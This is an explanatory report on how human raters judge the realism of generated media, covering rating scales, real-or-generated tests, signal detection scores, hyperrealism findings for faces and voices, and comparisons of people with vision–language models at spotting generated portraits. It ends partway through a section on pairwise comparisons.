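# How people judge the realism of generated media: raters, context effects and the validity of ratings

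## What is being measured when people rate generated media?

Generated media are images, video, speech and text produced by a computer model rather than recorded or made by a person. To find out how convincing these items are, researchers usually show or play them to people and ask a question about them. The people who judge the items are called raters, though speech researchers mostly say listeners and radiologists say readers. Researchers turn the answers into scores, and what the scores measure depends a good deal on how they asked the question.

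Suppose a model has generated a portrait of a woman beside a window. The light is flattering and every eyelash is sharp, but the skin has no pores and one earring blends into the hair. A researcher could ask raters about this picture in at least four ways.

A rater told to "Rate its realism from 1 to 5" has to judge how realistic the item is. The rater might give the portrait a 3, because most of it could pass for a photograph but the earring could not. *RealRAG* (2025), a paper on image generation, uses a similar question, "How would you rate the realism of the images?", on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Researchers then average the ratings. The best-known such average is the mean opinion score (MOS), for which raters score single items on a labelled scale, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

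A real-or-generated test asks raters whether an item is real or generated and allows only those two answers. If an earring reveals that a portrait was generated, the rater answers "generated" and has no way to add that the rest was convincing. In medical imaging, this test is often called a visual Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a questioner try to tell a machine from a person by their written replies.

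In a pairwise comparison, raters say which of two pictures looks more real, so their judgment of one picture depends on the other. They would choose the portrait of the woman at the window over a cruder one with six fingers on one hand, but not over a passport photograph. In a stricter version, the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), one picture is always real and the other always generated, and the rater must identify a specified one, such as the real one.

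"Rate its quality" would probably get a 5. The portrait is sharp and well lit, and nobody mentioned realism.

So raters can judge the same picture excellent, middling or fake without any of them being mistaken. Conversely, a blurred phone snapshot would get a low quality rating, but hardly anyone would doubt that it came from a phone.

### Realism and its neighbours

Realism is how far an item appears to be a genuine photograph or recording. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, describes it more generally, calling an item realistic if it appears to have been produced in a particular way. That process can be represented by a probability distribution P, for instance over all the photographs that cameras take of the world, and a realistic item is a plausible draw from P. Whether an item is realistic therefore depends on P. Theis gives the example of an image from MNIST, a set of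 small scans of handwritten digits, which is unrealistic as a natural photograph but realistic as an MNIST digit. Similarly, poreless skin makes the portrait less realistic as a family snapshot but hardly matters if the portrait is judged as a retouched cosmetics advertisement. Raters who are asked only whether it is realistic must each choose which of the two to judge it as.

A plausible draw is not the same as a probable one. Theis imagines a program that simulates N tosses of a coin with a very slight bias towards heads. The single most probable output is heads every time, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a bug. Theis therefore proposes a different measure, on which low values mean realistic:

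U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. With logarithms to base 2, −log P(x) is roughly N for any sequence of N tosses. A typical messy sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so K is also about N and U is near zero. A very short program can print the unbroken run of heads, so K is tiny and U is large. The formula cannot replace raters, because no program can compute K in general and Theis has an idealised observer in mind. But it gives realism a meaning that doesn't depend on raters' answers, so those answers can be wrong.

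Quality is how good an item is as a picture or a recording. *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (Aziz, Rehman and colleagues, 2024) lists sharpness, colour fidelity and the absence of artifacts under quality, and its questionnaire measures quality separately from photorealism. But Theis notes that many technical papers use "perceptual quality" where others use "realism", so the name of a score does not reliably indicate what raters were asked.

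Aesthetic appeal is also separate from realism. A passport photograph can be realistic without being attractive. In *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether image generators get facts right, raters score image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction separately.

Fidelity to the prompt means that the picture shows what the user's text asked for. If the prompt for the portrait was "an old man with a dog", the portrait has no fidelity, but its realism is unchanged. Factual accuracy is closely related. Yu and colleagues discuss a prompt for a convex lens that makes parallel light rays converge. A generator could return an image that looks like a photograph but shows the rays going the wrong way. Under their rules, a factual error alone does not lower the quality score; the rater has to see a separate defect, such as blur or a distorted structure.

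Physical plausibility is whether the scene could exist, for example whether the shadows match the position of the sun and the earrings don't merge with the ear. Raters treat physical errors as evidence that a picture is artificial, so plausibility overlaps with realism more than the other qualities do. But a painted bowl of fruit can be plausible without looking like a photograph, and a real photograph of a tourist propping up the Leaning Tower of Pisa shows something impossible. In *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images* (2023), 30 participants rated technical quality, "rationality" (roughly, whether the content makes sense) and overall naturalness, each from 1 to 5, in a collection of 6,049 images. Researchers differ on where plausibility ends and image quality begins. Yu and colleagues count solid objects that pass through one another as a defect of image quality, though one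 might expect it to count as a failure of plausibility.

Indistinguishability from real items differs from all of these because it is a property of a whole set of items. If a generator returned the same flawless portrait for every prompt, each copy would look realistic, but a rater who saw several could tell they were generated. Formal work, which Theis reviews, measures the divergence between the distribution of generated items and the distribution of real ones. If the divergence is zero, nobody can tell the two apart. No rating of a single picture can establish that. Even a count of correct answers needs careful interpretation, because it reflects both a rater's ability to tell generated items from real ones (sensitivity) and any tendency to favour one answer (criterion).

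### Naturalness

Speech researchers usually ask about naturalness, meaning how far a voice sounds like a human speaking, rather than realism. Listeners typically rate the naturalness of short isolated sentences, and according to King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, they usually get no explanation of what "natural" means. King thinks they are likely to confuse it with audio quality. Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025), in *What is Naturalness?*, repeat the complaint that the concept is "nebulous" and distinguish two parts of it, human-likeness and appropriateness, which is whether a voice suits its intended use. For example, a voice that sounds exactly like a person may be inappropriate for a cartoon robot.

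Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in a listening study, *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. On each trial, a listener hears two agents speak the same reply to a customer. Half the listeners answer "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other half say which agent they would prefer to talk to. Both groups hear the same pairs, so any difference between their answers must come from the question or from chance differences between the groups. The answers could differ because a bored or curt agent may sound more human than an enthusiastic one without being the one customers want.

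The difficulty is greater with accents. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* takes up a recent proposal to define a voice's naturalness as its closeness to a prototypical human voice. Theis's definition gives a different answer for unusual speakers. Very hoarse speakers and beginners in English are real people, so their voices are plausible draws from the distribution of human voices, however far they are from the prototype. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) worded the same five-point question in four ways, asking how natural the speech sounds, how human-like, how natural as native speech, and how natural as non-native speech. A rater could reasonably give a Japanese learner's English a 5 for human-likeness and a 1 for naturalness as native speech.

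It is hard to say which wording is right without knowing what the voice is for. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for people who review papers in the field, asks only that authors make sure they and their listeners understand the question in the same way, and that they report the question. It adds that authors often write "naturalness" in the paper when the question they gave listeners used a different word.

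### Where the tasks came from

The five-point scale comes from telephone engineering. Engineers wanted to know whether the people using a connection thought it was good enough, so they asked them. The standard reference is *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as P.800, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards. The ITU still lists it as in force. Its predecessor under the same title, ITU's P.80 (1993), already had an annex on absolute category rating, in which a listener hears one sample and picks one of several labelled categories, with nothing to compare it to. By then, telephone engineers had been running listening and conversation opinion tests for decades.

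Those tests concerned how a telephone line affects a voice that everyone knows to be human. Speech synthesis researchers adopted the scale for a different question, whether the voice is human at all. King credits the Blizzard Challenge, a series of speech synthesis competitions that began in 2005, with making MOS the standard for naturalness. Cooper and colleagues accordingly tell authors to cite P.800 when they asked listeners about quality and the Blizzard protocol when they asked about naturalness.

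Forced choice comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, repeatedly lifted pairs of weights and noted which felt heavier. Later experimenters made the choice "forced" by removing the option of answering "no difference". A judge can pick the heavier of two weights without saying how heavy either one feels, and a rater can likewise pick the more realistic of two portraits without saying how realistic either one looks.

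Real-or-generated tests in medicine are based mainly on the reader study in radiology. In a reader study, several radiologists read the same set of scans, and the investigators, who know from other evidence which patients were ill, count the hits and false alarms. Real-or-generated tests use nearly the same design, but the radiologists judge whether each scan is generated or real instead of whether the patient is ill or healthy. Radiologists train for years to find disease, but that training doesn't cover detecting generated scans.

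### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. It is valid to the extent that evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of the thing in question. A bathroom scale that reads 71 kilograms three times in a row is reliable, and its readings are a valid measure of weight. They would be just as repeatable if someone used them to measure fitness, but nearly useless for that purpose, because a heavy rower and a heavy smoker may get the same number. Validity therefore belongs to a particular interpretation of the number, not to the instrument.

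Ratings are reliable if they would come out much the same with other raters, with other items or on another day, and statistics can estimate this. Reliable ratings can still measure something other than realism. Fifty raters could all give the portrait at the window a 4 for realism because they were all responding to how sharp it is. Showing that repeatable ratings measure realism takes separate tests.

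A rating depends on the rater, the task and the context as well as the item. A professional retoucher judging the portrait may give less weight to the earring than to the skin. A rater who would have chosen 3 on a scale has to answer yes or no if the task changes to a yes-or-no question. The context includes the pictures that came before, the examples in the instructions, and the rater's beliefs about how many of the pictures are fake. But a published average is usually labelled only with the name of the system that made the item.

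### What rests on the ratings

Researchers use that average to decide which system counts as better. King writes that researchers evaluate synthetic speech mostly to show that one system beats another, and that papers without such a result are much harder to publish.

Researchers also use human ratings to judge automatic metrics, which are programs that score items without raters. Aziz and colleagues argue that such metrics need checking against human judgment because people are the ones who will look at the pictures. *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* (2019) describes such a check for generated pictures of flooded houses and streets. Each rater labelled 50 images as real or fake, half of them real floods, with no time limit. The researchers then looked for the automatic method whose scores best matched those labels, because human evaluation was too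 expensive to repeat for every style of image they could generate.

The link is even closer in speech, because the most popular metrics are models trained on past ratings to predict how listeners would score a new recording. Onda and colleagues note that developers now use these predictions to select training data and as rewards in training new speech generators. If the original listeners were actually judging audio quality, this training rewards audio quality, even if the score is called something else.

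## How is a real-or-generated test scored?

The obvious score for a real-or-generated test is accuracy, the percentage of items that a rater labels correctly. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 portraits, half of them photographs and half generated. Ana, the more suspicious rater, catches 45 of the 50 generated portraits but also labels 25 of the 50 photographs as generated. Ben catches only 35 of the generated portraits but mislabels only 15 photographs. Both label 70 portraits correctly, so both are 70% accurate, but Ana would be more useful to a picture editor who wants to keep fakes out, and Ben would be less likely to reject a photographer's genuine work.

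Accuracy also depends on the proportion of generated items. If only 10 of the 100 portraits were generated and both raters judged the same way as before, Ben would still be 70% accurate, but Ana would drop to 54%. With 90 generated portraits, she would rise to 86%. A rater who answered "real" every time, perhaps without looking, would be 50% accurate on the balanced set and 90% on the set with 10 generated portraits.

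### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from research on radar, replaces accuracy with two scores. Both come from a pair of proportions. H, the hit rate, is the share of generated items that the rater calls generated. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of real items that the rater calls generated. Sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

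c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Ana has H = 0.90 and F = 0.50. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.50) is 0, her d' is 1.28 and her c is −0.64. Ben has H = 0.70 and F = 0.30. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52, his d' is 1.05 and his c is 0. Ana is somewhat better at telling the portraits apart, but she loses that advantage by leaning towards answering "generated".

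The formulas come from a simple model of how a rater decides. Each portrait gives the rater an impression of how artificial it looks. This impression varies among both photographs and generated portraits, but the generated ones look more artificial on average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d'. The rater sets a cut-off and calls everything beyond it generated. The criterion is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the averages. Ana's cut-off is low, so she readily calls portraits generated. If she moved it to the midpoint, her accuracy would rise to about 74%.

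This picture assumes that both kinds of portrait follow a bell curve with the same spread. A generator that produces some botched faces and some flawless ones may well break that assumption. In that case d' changes a little with the cut-off, which could be enough to erase a lead as small as Ana's over Ben.

The sign of c depends on whether generated or human items count as the "signal", and papers differ on this. In this report the signal is a generated item, so a positive c means a lean towards "real". *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) treats the human item as the signal and reports a criterion of −0.24 for faces. That also means a lean towards "real", and would be +0.24 under the convention used here. Swapping the signal does not change d'.

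Pooling raters' answers before calculating d' and c can lower measured sensitivity and hide individual leanings. Suppose Carl is as trusting as Ana is suspicious, with H = 0.50 and F = 0.10. His d' is 1.28, the same as hers, and his c is +0.64. Pooling their answers gives H = 0.70 and F = 0.30, the same as Ben's. Their measured sensitivity falls to 1.05, and their strong, opposite leanings cancel out. Calculating d' for each rater and then averaging keeps the sensitivity at 1.28. The average criterion is still zero, however, so it helps to know how widely the individual values spread.

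### Tests that prevent a lean

Researchers can also design the test so that a rater's tendency to answer "real" doesn't affect the score. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, the rater sees each generated portrait paired with a photograph and has to choose which one is real, so even a trusting rater can't call both real.

In terms of the bell curves, the rater no longer needs a cut-off, only a comparison. The answer is correct whenever the generated portrait gives the more artificial impression of the two. The difference between the impressions averages d', and because both impressions vary, its standard deviation is √2 rather than 1. Working backwards from the proportion of correct answers gives:

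d' = √2 z(proportion correct)

Ana should get about 82% of such pairs right and Ben about 77%, although both scored 70% on single portraits. A 2AFC is easier than a single-item test because the rater has two pieces of evidence for each answer. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a d' of 0.95 in a 2AFC but 1.35 in a single-item test if the rater has no lean.

Raters can still lean towards a position, such as the picture on the left or the first of two texts. Researchers vary which position holds the generated item to counter this, and they can also measure the lean. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, ran a 2AFC with text in which 3,824 people made one judgment each. Everyone read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and one by a GPT model. Half had to pick the human answer and half the AI answer. Zhao and colleagues counted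 a hit when the target came first and the reader chose the first answer, so their criterion measures a preference for the first or second answer, not a lean towards "human".

The reported d' is z(H) − z(F), without an adjustment for the easier two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) task. Dividing it by √2 makes it comparable with d' from a single-item test. When people looked for the AI answer, their d' was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against the newer GPT-5, or about 0.96 and 0.54 after the division. When they looked for the human answer in the same pairs, their d' was lower, at 1.10 and 0.27 before the division. Finding one answer also identifies the other, yet the scores differed, so the wording of the question still matters in a 2AFC test.

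Some papers also cause confusion by calling any test with two possible answers a 2AFC. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses the term for a test in which raters saw one face at a time. A reader who took that label literally and applied the √2 formula to Ana and Ben would give both a d' of 0.74, which is too low for each and hides the difference between them.

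In another design, raters judge several items at once and must give a fixed number of each answer. In *Enhanced Magnetic Resonance Image Synthesis with Contrast-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks*, Denck, Guehring and colleagues (2021) tested whether experts could recognise generated knee scans. They worried that experts who know they are in such a test become suspicious and call too many scans generated, so they showed the scans in grids of six, three real and three generated, and had the experts mark equal numbers of each.

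Under this rule, each time an expert accepts a generated scan as real, they must also call a real scan in the grid generated. The two kinds of error are therefore equally frequent, so H and F add up to 1 and the criterion is always zero. Accuracy then doesn't depend on how suspicious the expert is. But because errors come in pairs, six answers provide less independent information than they would in an ordinary test. The expert also compares the scans with each other, which makes the task more like a 2AFC, and neither formula for d' fits it exactly. Finally, the results can't be used to estimate how readily the expert would call a single scan generated at work, because the rule removes the effect of that tendency.

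Two experts labelled 150 scans as real or generated. A technologist with more than 15 years of experience was right 71% of the time, and a radiologist with five years was right 48% of the time. Denck and colleagues combine these results into an error rate of 40.5% and conclude that the generated and real scans are comparable in quality. But 71% is well above chance, so the technologist could often tell them apart. The experts also complained that some of the real scans looked poor. Denck and colleagues had reduced the resolution of those scans to match the rest, which may have made the generated scans harder to pick out without making them more realistic.

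### HYPE and the 50% error rate

The best-known attempt to turn the real-or-generated test into a standard benchmark is *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), which tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. A GAN consists of one network that generates images and another that classifies images as real or generated, and the first is trained using the second's classifications. HYPE has people do the second network's task, in a timed and an untimed version.

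The timed version measures how long a rater needs to see an image to judge whether it is real. After a countdown, an image appears, at first for half a second, followed by four patterns of visual noise that keep the rater from studying the afterimage. The rater answers "real" or "fake" and learns whether the answer was right. In what psychologists call a staircase procedure, consistently correct answers shorten the next exposures and errors lengthen them, between limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Over a block of 150 images, half of them generated, the exposure should settle near the time at which the rater is right about three times in four. Each rater completes three blocks, and the score is the average of the most frequent exposure time in each. More realistic images take longer to judge, so they score higher. For pictures of faces 64 pixels square, the score was 439 milliseconds for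 StyleGAN and 364 for an older generator, ProGAN. Two weaker generators, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, both scored the minimum of 100 milliseconds, so the timed version couldn't show which was worse.

The untimed version shows each rater 50 real and 50 generated images with no time limit, and the score is the percentage of wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues told raters about the equal split, because raters' beliefs about the proportion of fakes can change their answers and some raters might have learned the split from online forums. This version took each rater about 10 minutes and cost about $60 per generator, compared with an hour and $360 for the timed version.

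Both versions used 30 raters for each run because the margin of error began to level off at around that number. Zhou and colleagues recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, a rater had to correctly label at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes in a separate test that included fakes from several generators. Raters then earned two cents for each correct label. The scores therefore come from people who had already shown some skill and had a reason to try, not from the general public.

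The table gives the main results for faces in the untimed version. The last two columns come from applying the formulas above to the published error rates, which combine the responses of all raters for each generator.

| Generator and picture size | Errors on generated faces | Errors on real faces | All errors (HYPE score) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, 64 pixels | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% | −0.04 | 0.29 |
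| ProGAN, 64 pixels | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| BEGAN, 64 pixels | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 2.63 | −0.22 |
| WGAN-GP, 64 pixels | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.68 | −0.28 |
| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels | 28.4% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 1.19 | 0.02 |

The large StyleGAN pictures in the last row were made with the "truncation trick", which makes a generator's output less varied but usually cleaner. Without it, the score was 19.0%.

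In the top row, raters called 62.2% of StyleGAN's small faces real, but they also called 60.7% of the real photographs real. H was therefore 0.378 and F was 0.393, with z-values of −0.31 and −0.27. That makes d' about −0.04, practically zero, and c about 0.29. The raters couldn't tell the two kinds of picture apart, and the 62.2% mainly reflects their tendency to call pictures of either kind real.

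In a balanced test, an overall error rate of 50% always means that H and F are equal, so d' is zero for the pooled answers. This can happen because raters can't tell real media from generated media, but also because they call everything real or click at random. Screening raters and paying them for correct answers makes the last two explanations less likely in HYPE. In a study without these measures, the result could be due to bored raters rather than an excellent generator.

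The figure also applies only to the pictures in the test. A face 64 pixels square has hardly any skin texture or stray hair that could show it was generated, and real photographs at that size don't look very real either. When StyleGAN produced faces 1,024 pixels square, the error rate was 27.6%. Zhou and colleagues note that a score is relative to the real images in the comparison.

It is even harder to show that real and generated items no longer differ. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a "failure of encoding", in which the items contain no information about their origin, from a "failure of readout", in which the information is there but people miss it. They trained a simple statistical model on features of the paired answers, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It identified the source of GPT-5's answers with 92.5% accuracy, while people's sensitivity was modest at best. People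 still relied on length, which had been a good clue to GPT-4's answers but no longer separated GPT-5's from human ones. GPT-5, judging the same pairs, reached a d' of about 2. Poor human performance therefore shows only that those people didn't find a difference. Showing that no difference exists would require testing other judges, and a better judge might still find one later.

### Hyperrealism and negative sensitivity

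Raters can also do worse than chance. In hyperrealism, they judge generated items to be real more often than they judge real items to be real, so H is smaller than F and d' is negative. Zhou and colleagues used the word in 2019 for any HYPE score above 50%, which is equivalent when a test has equal numbers of real and generated items. StyleGAN's score of 50.7% met that definition, but its margin of error, from 48.2% to 53.1%, included 50%.

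*AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) provides clearer evidence. The researchers showed 315 people faces one at a time from a pool of 400 generated faces and 400 photographs matched to them in age, race, gender and general appearance. Mean accuracy was 48.2%, which at first seemed to show plain guessing.

Miller and colleagues reanalyzed these data by the race of the face. Raters had judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the real ones. For the other faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%. Accuracy was therefore about 41% for White faces (average d' = −0.59) and about 50% for the rest. Because White faces made up a quarter of the pool, overall accuracy was about 48%, which had looked like guessing on all faces.

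They then ran the test again with 124 new raters, all White Americans, using only the White faces. The raters judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human, and d' averaged −0.49. (The pooled percentages alone would give about −0.38, another case of pooling hiding some of the effect.)

Raters who guess will average a d' of zero over many faces, so a reliably negative d' means that raters are responding to some real difference between real and generated faces but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. If everyone in the new experiment had given the opposite answer each time, they would have been about 57% accurate.

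Miller and colleagues think the averageness of generated faces misleads people. Generators learn the most common features of the faces in their training data, so the faces they produce are unusually well-proportioned, familiar and easy to forget. People take these qualities as signs of a real person. The generator, StyleGAN2, was trained on a set of faces that was about 69% White, which would explain why the effect appeared only for White faces. In their second experiment, with 610 adults, ratings of such qualities distinguished the generated faces from the real ones, and a computer model that used these ratings classified the faces with high accuracy.

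The explanation is plausible but not settled. Ivory and colleagues point to later work in which statistical averageness did not reliably predict how real a generated face looked. The choice of faces also matters. Miller and colleagues note that one earlier report of the effect used generated faces chosen for looking especially realistic, which favours the result. Their own pool left out faces with obvious rendering faults. They argue that people who post fake portraits online also discard the faulty ones. This is a fair defence, but it limits the finding to faces that pass such a check, rather than everything the generator makes.

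Later studies have found hyperrealism less often than the name suggests. Ivory and colleagues tested 172 young adults on faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. Participants were 65.5% accurate, with a d' of 0.85, and called about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones real. Ivory and colleagues also tested cloned voices, for which accuracy was 54% and d' was 0.20. In one experiment in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human, but they said the same of 62% of the real voices, so the clones were not hyperrealistic. Sensitivity was 0.10, too close to zero to rule out chance, and listeners had a lean towards "human" of 0.29. There may be exceptions to this average result, since a few individual clones sounded more real than the people they imitated.

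### The 2026 portrait study

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports very different results for how well people can tell real portraits from generated ones. The study used 70 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public collection of portraits. In July 2025, two generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, each wrote a description of every photograph and then made a new portrait from their own description. Volunteers first saw four practice portraits and were told the right answers. They then judged 20 portraits one at a time, 10 real and five from each generator, with no time limit and no feedback.

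Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalysed the answers of 1,667 adults from the public data and gave the same test to 19 vision–language models (AI systems that take both images and text as input). The adults were 85% accurate overall. They were right about 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the generated portraits, so overall they hardly favoured either answer. They detected 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9% of the Imagen 3 ones.

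The table compares the age groups with four of the models, which Kim and colleagues tested in June and July 2026. The d' values for the last two models are calculated from their published rates of correct answers.

| Judge | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their 20s | 88.5% | 2.33 | near 0 |
| Adults in their 30s | 87.7% | 2.27 | near 0 |
| Adults in their 40s | 80.5% | 1.76 | near 0 |
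| Adults in their 50s | 71.8% | 1.24 | near 0 |
| Adults in their 60s | 65.9% | 0.87 | near 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

Accuracy falls steeply with age. The signal detection scores show that older adults were worse at telling the portraits apart, not more trusting or more suspicious as a group. Some of the decline may come from the screens they used. Kim and Kim found that accuracy dropped by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people on phones but only 0.2 among people on computers. The volunteers had found the test through social media and online communities, and only 79 of them were in their 60s, so the table is a poor guide to how well older people in general would do.

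Among the models, accuracy did not always track sensitivity. Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 generated portraits but also labeled 15 of the 66 photographs as generated. Its accuracy was therefore about the same as that of adults in their 20s, although its sensitivity (d' = 3.41) was much higher. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity would be about 96% accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 had about the same sensitivity as adults in their 50s, but its accuracy was almost eight points lower because it labeled more than two thirds of the photographs as generated. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias and labeled nearly every image as real.

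Fable's detection rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite, so its d' can't be calculated directly. The usual remedy is to add half an item to each count. H becomes 132.5/133 instead of 132/132 and F becomes 15.5/67, which gives the values in the table. The remedy has a larger effect on short tests. A person who labelled all 20 portraits correctly would get a d' of only 3.38, so no volunteer could have matched Fable's score. Kim and colleagues also pooled the answers of everyone in their 20s before applying the remedy, which raised that group's d' only to 2.41. The margins of error for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 lie entirely above this, so the short test probably doesn't explain their lead over young adults.

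The claim that people are better balanced than the models is less secure. Kim and colleagues compare individual models with averages over dozens or hundreds of people. As with Ana and Carl, many suspicious and many trusting people can cancel out, leaving an average near zero. The 19 models also lean in both directions, so their average would look more moderate than most of them do. A fairer test would compare the spread among models with the spread among people, while allowing for the fact that 20 answers show little about any one person's lean.

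The models' answers were also unstable. Like the volunteers, each model saw four labelled examples before the test. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different examples, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, partly because some models give different answers even to identical requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 still averaged about 92% over five repetitions.

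An accuracy of 85% is far higher than the near-chance results for StyleGAN2 faces and the near-chance average for deepfake detection in a recent meta-analysis. Kim and colleagues suggest that their task was unusually narrow and controlled. Volunteers judged only portraits from a curated pool, half of them real and half generated, and had just seen labelled examples from the same two generators. Someone scrolling past a fake profile picture has none of these advantages. Kim and colleagues also suggest that people may be learning to recognise AI images from daily exposure, but they can't test this with their data.

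The generators probably matter as much as the task. StyleGAN2 was trained to produce faces resembling those in FFHQ, the collection that also supplied the real faces in Miller and colleagues' experiment. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 are general-purpose generators and worked from a written description. Their portraits could be sharper and more flattering than StyleGAN2's and still be easier to tell from ordinary Flickr photographs. Volunteers' reports fit this, since the clue they ticked most often was a painting-like or artificial appearance.

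The models' accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 92.8%, but much of that range comes from their bias toward one answer. With the same sensitivity and no bias, Llama 4 Maverick would have scored about 71%. The range is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Kim and colleagues' argument that the portraits weren't trivially easy. The age differences are better evidence that the test was demanding.

Kim and Kim's study also does not show that people can now spot the output of ChatGPT-era generators in general. In October 2025, while that study's volunteers were still working on their portraits, Kramer, Jones and colleagues reported the finding stated in their paper's title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

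## Which answer format and how many raters give repeatable ratings?

To rank several generators, researchers usually ask raters to score items on a scale or choose between two items, rather than say whether each item is real or generated. Some now ask raters to mark the faulty parts of a picture. Raters agree more closely in some of these formats than in others, though sometimes only because the question is easier.

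### Rating scales

The categories of the usual five-point scale (bad, poor, fair, good and excellent) are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. A mean opinion score treats the distances as equal. Suppose every rater gives system A a 4, while half give system B a 3 and half give it a 5. Both average 4. But if going from good to excellent is twice as big an improvement as going from fair to good, B is better, and if it is half as big, A is better. The ratings alone don't show how big raters think each step is.

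An ordinal regression model does not assume that the steps between ratings are equal. It extends the model behind d', in which a rater has one cut-off between "real" and "generated". On a five-point scale the rater has four cut-offs, and ordinal regression estimates their positions from the data.

Cut-offs also differ between raters. Suppose Dana rates four portraits 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Eli rates the same portraits 2, 3, 4 and 5. They agree about the order and the gaps, but Dana rates each portrait one point lower. This doesn't bias a comparison between systems if both rate every system. But if Dana mostly rates system A and Eli mostly rates system B, B gains almost a point over A just because Eli rates higher.

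*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021) reports a retest of 187 systems, counting natural speech as one, in which each listener rated one sample from every system. A severe listener therefore lowered all 187 scores alike, so differences in severity did not bias the comparison between systems. When such a test would take too long, researchers can estimate each rater's severity with a statistical model, but only if the raters' assignments overlap enough to distinguish a severe rater from a poor batch of items.

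Scales also work less well as systems improve. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that mean opinion scores saturate, leaving little room to separate systems once most of them earn high ratings. The practical ceiling can be well below 5. In *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), 200 listeners rated the naturalness of real recordings and of 20 speech systems released between 2022 and 2024. Real speech averaged only 3.70. The four best systems scored 3.41, 3.36, 3.33 and 3.28, each with a margin of error of 0.13 or 0.14, so the ratings couldn't establish their order.

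According to Minixhofer and colleagues, earlier tests had put three of the 20 systems level with real speech and four above it. In the new test, all 20 had lower mean opinion scores than real speech. They warn that listeners and questionnaires differ too much to compare scores from separate studies. Cooper and colleagues likewise call mean opinion scores relative. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) examines one reason, which is that raters tend to spread their answers over the whole scale whatever the range of quality. A score of 3.70 for real speech therefore doesn't mean that people find it only moderately natural.

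### Pairwise comparisons

Choosing between two items requires no cut-off, as in a 2AFC test, so Dana and Eli would pick the same portrait from any pair, however severe Dana is. Comparisons can also separate systems with nearly equal ratings on a scale. In Minixhofer and colleagues' test, Vevo and F5-TTS scored 3.36 and 3.33 on the five-point scale. When listeners compared each with real recordings, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better), Vevo averaged 0.08 and F5-TTS −0.34. The margin of error was 0.18 for each, so chance doesn't easily explain the difference. E2-TTS had the highest rating on the five-point scale but scored lower than Vevo and MaskGCT in the comparisons, although their margins of error overlap.

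To turn many choices into one score per system, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^βA / (e^βA + e^βB)

Rearranging this gives the gap between two strengths from the proportion p of comparisons that A wins:

βA − βB = ln(p / (1 − p))

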